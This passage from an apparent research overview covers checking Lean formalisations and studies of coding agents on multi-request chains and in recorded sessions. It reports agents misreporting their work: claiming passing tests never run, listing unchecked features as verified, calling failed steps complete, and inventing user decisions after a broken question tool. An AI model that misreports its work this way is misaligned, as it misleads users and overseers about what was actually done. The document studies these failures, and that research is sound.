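A new specification can also be checked by writing a program and proving that it meets the specification. This exposes contradictory statements, because no program can satisfy them, and sometimes very weak ones, if the agent detects that a trivial program satisfies them. Repeated formalisation, as in VeriMed, finds places where a model interprets the text differently from one attempt to the next.

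If the source is already a program, software can do the translation without a language model. *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that translation by a model may cause "semantic drift", and derives Lean versions of Rust programs mechanically. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code and generates a theorem that any valid Lean translation must satisfy. Models then produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook. This settles whether the translation is faithful to its source, but any mistake in the source will remain in the translation. It also doesn't help when the specification is written in ordinary language.

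### What a reader of a Lean proof still has to check

Human reading remains the final check. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, the reader first has to establish whether the statement in the code matches the theorem in the paper. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, although nobody can prove it.

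An expert spots that mistake at once. Other statements are far longer when you count the definitions they depend on. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a proof in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups.

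The author considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning holds for errors that make a theorem false. The classification lists every finite simple group, so if a faulty definition left one off the list, the statement would be false and could not be proved. But if a faulty definition were so broad that the list included every group, the proof would be easy and worthless. CLEVER's flawed references have the same asymmetry, so a reader with limited time should look first for definitions that are too broad.

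The reader also has to compile the code, which can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and Xena reports running out of memory before Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Compiling isn't quite enough, since Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or add an unproved axiom. Sosso and colleagues searched their agents' output for both.

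Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the one the reader cares about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who knew only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that Lean had checked a proof of the whole conjecture.

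## Coding agents in real projects

On a real project, a coding agent usually receives a series of requests and builds each change on the code from the last, so a requirement it misreads early on can affect everything that follows. Researchers have studied this with long chains of test requests and with recordings of developers using agents at work.

### Chains of 20 requests

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a November 2026 study by two researchers at Amazon, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. The researchers turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent gets each request in a new conversation, along with the code it produced for the previous request. Hidden tests check the result, but the agent isn't told the outcome and gets the next request whether or not its code passed.

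On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given singly and 51% of chains. This gap exaggerates the difference in performance because the first figure counts requests and the second counts whole chains. An agent with an independent 95% chance of completing each request would complete 20 without a failure 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents did so in 39% of attempts. The 51% also includes chains in which an agent made a mistake and repaired it before the end.

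Better evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes comes from giving an agent the same requests on different starting code. These are the percentages of next requests that failed, not counting tests that were already failing:

| Model | After its own undetected mistake | Same requests on the developers' code | After it repaired the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8 | 13.1 | 5.7 |
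| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

The difference between the first two columns could be due to chance for Claude Fable 5, but not for the other two models. The last column makes repair look better than it is. Agents did better after a repair than on the developers' own code, which suggests that they mostly repaired mistakes in the easier chains.

When all the earlier requests had passed their tests, agents did almost as well starting from their own code as from the developers' code.

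### How a mistake becomes a premise

An agent in a new conversation has no memory of earlier requests, so it has to work out from the code what the user wanted. In one chain of requests, request 8 asked for three markers (decorators) that a programmer can write above a function to turn it into a command. Two of them, for arguments and options, also had to work alone. GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9 asked for the markers to work together on one function and didn't mention using them alone. Because the markers were new, GPT-5.6 concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and rewrote them so that the argument and option markers no longer worked alone. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

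This was an unstated assumption about how much of the earlier behaviour the user wanted to keep. It was easy to make, since only 12 of 24 attempts at request 9 passed.

Claude Fable 5 made the opposite mistake in another chain. Request 2 had changed an output format, but the visible tests still expected the old one because the benchmark hid the updated tests. Two requests later, while adding something unrelated, the agent saw the visible tests fail and restored the old format. On a real project, a developer would probably have updated the tests along with the format, so the benchmark made this mistake more likely than usual.

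It is hard to tell how many failures start with a misread meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled all 4,787 failed requests by cause:

| Cause | Share | What it could be in the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Broke behaviour outside the request | 28% | An ordinary bug, or a silent assumption about what to keep |
| Left out part of the specification | 14% | An omission |
| Wrong logic | 11% | An ordinary bug or a misreading |
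| New code that the tested path never reaches | 7% | Mostly an ordinary bug |
| A suspected fault in the benchmark, such as a test stricter than the specification | 33% | Possibly a silent assumption that the test rejects |
| Other or unlabelled | 7% | Unclear |

The suspected benchmark faults matter most for this question, because an agent can fail an overly strict test without contradicting the specification. Claude Fable 5.1 reran 1,733 doubtful cases and confirmed 795 of them as faults in the tests, but these labels are rough, since two models chose the same label only 55% of the time in an earlier check. A chart in the study also attributes 19% of failures to "unverified assumptions", while its table puts that cause in a group that totals only 4%. The study therefore can't separate misread meaning from ordinary faults, although the omissions are fairly clear.

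Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but the tests hardly helped. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, offer the familiar explanation that an agent's own tests repeat its misreadings of the specification. In one of their tasks, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test with the arguments of an email command in the wrong order. It then changed its program to match the test, although the published standard in its workspace specified the correct order.

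Their 69 tasks are much harder than the Amazon chains, with two to four hours allowed for each step. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the nine models, completed only 18.5% of its attempts. Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. That gap probably overstates how much earlier mistakes harm later steps, because hard steps tend to come together and the experiment didn't control for this. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no problem.

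### Correction from outside

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested whether a second agent can catch what the first one missed. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and their verdicts were right 53% of the time on average. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The set was unusually hard because the agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already judged it finished. Some implementations were probably counted as wrong only because a test required more than the specification did, and no reviewer could have detected that.

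In another experiment, after each failed request, the agent learned only that verification had failed, then got one chance to repair its work. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model, but the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

The message came from the hidden tests, so it was always right. A user trying out the program can give the same feedback only about faults they recognise. For two models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare message for three rounds. Similarly, the shop owner could help more by pointing to the 1 March order than by complaining that refunds are wrong.

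### Overselling in recorded sessions

Records of real use mostly show how agents describe their work, not how well they understood the request. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research lab Transluce, covers about 8,600 sessions. Some come from the lab's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of sessions that developers recorded in their own projects.

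Transluce counts a session as overselling if the agent's messages would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of what it had done or checked, and if an accurate report would have been easy to give. The agent doesn't have to intend to mislead. It might present a guess as certain, leave out an error it saw, or claim work that never happened.

The researchers used Claude Fable to help develop detailed instructions for judging transcripts, then tested the instructions on a sample and corrected them by hand. Claude Opus 5 then judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol challenged every verdict of severe overselling.

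| Sessions | Number judged | Overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The 34.7% includes many small exaggerations. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it had no way to see the page. A single claim like this is enough to count towards the figure, even if the agent corrects it later. The sixfold gap between the two collections could come from differences in models, users or tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the post that inspired the category, says such behaviour is probably more common on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

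*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 agent reports, a rate similar to Transluce's. One author annotated the reports and another checked the labels, without using a model as judge. The result gives Transluce's method some support, but the reports also came from SWE-chat, so it isn't independent evidence about agents in general.

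One of Transluce's severe cases is a clear example of invented meaning. A user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers for later agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply 16 times. Each time, the agent inferred a specific choice, and it eventually saved a file of about a dozen decisions that the user had never made. The user noticed and asked where the answers had come from. Otherwise, later agents could have followed the file exactly and still built the wrong thing. A decision pin would have the same weakness if the system that stores it can't confirm that a person made the choice.

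### The closing summary as a translation

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a short summary of its work. This translates the program back into English, and it can add or lose meaning just as translating the specification into code can. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the program had a "Load more" button. In another, an agent raised a default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to expect all the findings. The search page still requested only 100, so nothing changed for the user.

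A summary can also be accurate and still omit a choice. For example, if it repeats the wording of the refund rule, it leaves out the starting day because the rule doesn't specify one.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of an agent's work such summaries mention. The data came from 5,851 SWE-chat sessions with 355,942 recorded actions, such as reading a file or running a command. In the 5,115 sessions with both a summary and a usable log, the summary mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. A model reconstructing the types of action from the summary alone had an F1 score of only 0.20.

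The one-in-eleven figure reflects the length of summaries more than their honesty. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a typical summary could cover only about 7% of the log however well the agent wrote it. A claim such as "I updated all the date functions" would count as covering one action even if it accurately described ten. Most users also don't want to know about every file an agent opened.

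Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims the log supported, but their check of that measurement failed. They judged 99 claims by hand, and the model they had used agreed with only 56% of those judgments, with a kappa of 0.185. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. The same model helped match claims to actions for the one-in-eleven figure, but they keep that figure because a lenient model could only make summaries look more complete.

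The hand-checked cases are more informative than the averages. In one, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. When agents departed from their original plans, their summaries also tended to resemble those plans more closely. This is worrying for anyone checking code against a specification, because such a summary describes what the agent meant to build rather than what it built. But the comparison sorted actions into only six broad types, so it can't show that any particular summary was false.

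*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests what a summary omits by comparing the next instructions someone gives after seeing only the summary with those given after the missing facts are restored. Under this test, an omission matters only if it would change those instructions.

Software can check summaries against the log fairly well. On 409 reports, Yang and colleagues' detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 60% when simply asked to find them. Such a check would expose the "infinite scroll" claim. It wouldn't help with the starting day, because a report that the program counts from delivery would be faithful to the log.

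### Whether people still need to read the code

If summaries can mislead and agents review each other's work poorly, one response is to have people read the code. Developers disagree about whether this will remain necessary.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic has described stages of automation in which people gradually stop reviewing code and improve the specifications and background information instead. When something goes wrong, the team asks what the model was missing and supplies it next time. Cherny said Anthropic was at the third stage and working towards the fourth, which Cherny had just reached personally. The approach depends on giving Claude ways to check its work from start to finish, along with automated review and restricted environments that limit the damage from mistakes. Cherny advises teams to make sure these checks are trustworthy before moving to the next stage.

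The argument for reading the code is that a specification never covers everything. Programmers discover questions while they write, and someone who sees only the results may never learn that a question came up. Repeated correction removes only the errors that show up in tests, measurements or complaints. It can also be lopsided, because researchers usually look for a bug when an experiment disappoints them, but not when a bug in the scoring makes their method look good.

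The refund program has the same problem. Suppose the owner meant the 14 days to start at purchase, but the program counts from delivery. Customers get extra time and have no reason to complain, so the mistake could last for years. If the owner meant delivery and the program counts from purchase, the first customer with a slow parcel will probably report it. Fixing the program only when customers complain would therefore leave the first mistake in place.

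The Amazon study gives each side some support. Agents did benefit from correction, even when the message contained no details, as Cherny's approach would predict. But the correction came from a reliable outside check, which the agents couldn't provide themselves. The study didn't test whether human readers would have done better than 53%, and they might not have. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which an interface for finding errors in agents' action logs increased people's confidence more than their accuracy.

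Reading the code also works only if the reader knows what to look for, because counting a refund period from delivery looks normal in code. But a reader can notice that somebody had to choose a starting day. Automated checks seem sufficient when people have already agreed on the behaviour in detail, as with a published file format. For a shop's refund policy or the scoring of a new experiment, somebody who knows the purpose should at least read the parts of the code that contain such choices.

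### Intent that nobody recorded

Recorded sessions contain the user's messages, the agent's actions and the resulting code. They don't contain what the user wanted but didn't write down, so researchers have to infer it, usually from the user's reaction.

Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of false claims agents make by collecting cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. These examples are dependable, but the method can't find mistakes that users missed. Even when users did react, Transluce found their reactions hard to interpret, since some users withdrew their complaints and some sessions ended early. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked at whether developers later changed the agent's code, but a developer might do that because the agent misunderstood or because the plan had changed.

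Using a model to reconstruct the user's goals doesn't solve this. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) has GPT-5.6 Terra read a recorded session and list the results the user asked for, with references to the relevant messages. This makes stated goals easier to check, but the model still has to guess the unstated ones, just as the coding agent did. If both guess that the refund period starts at delivery, the session will look like a success even if the user meant something else.

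To learn what users meant in doubtful cases, someone would have to ask them separately, preferably before they see the program. A log of the shop owner's session may not show which starting day the owner had in mind, because the rule and the program would be the same either way, and the owner might reply "thanks, looks good" in both cases.
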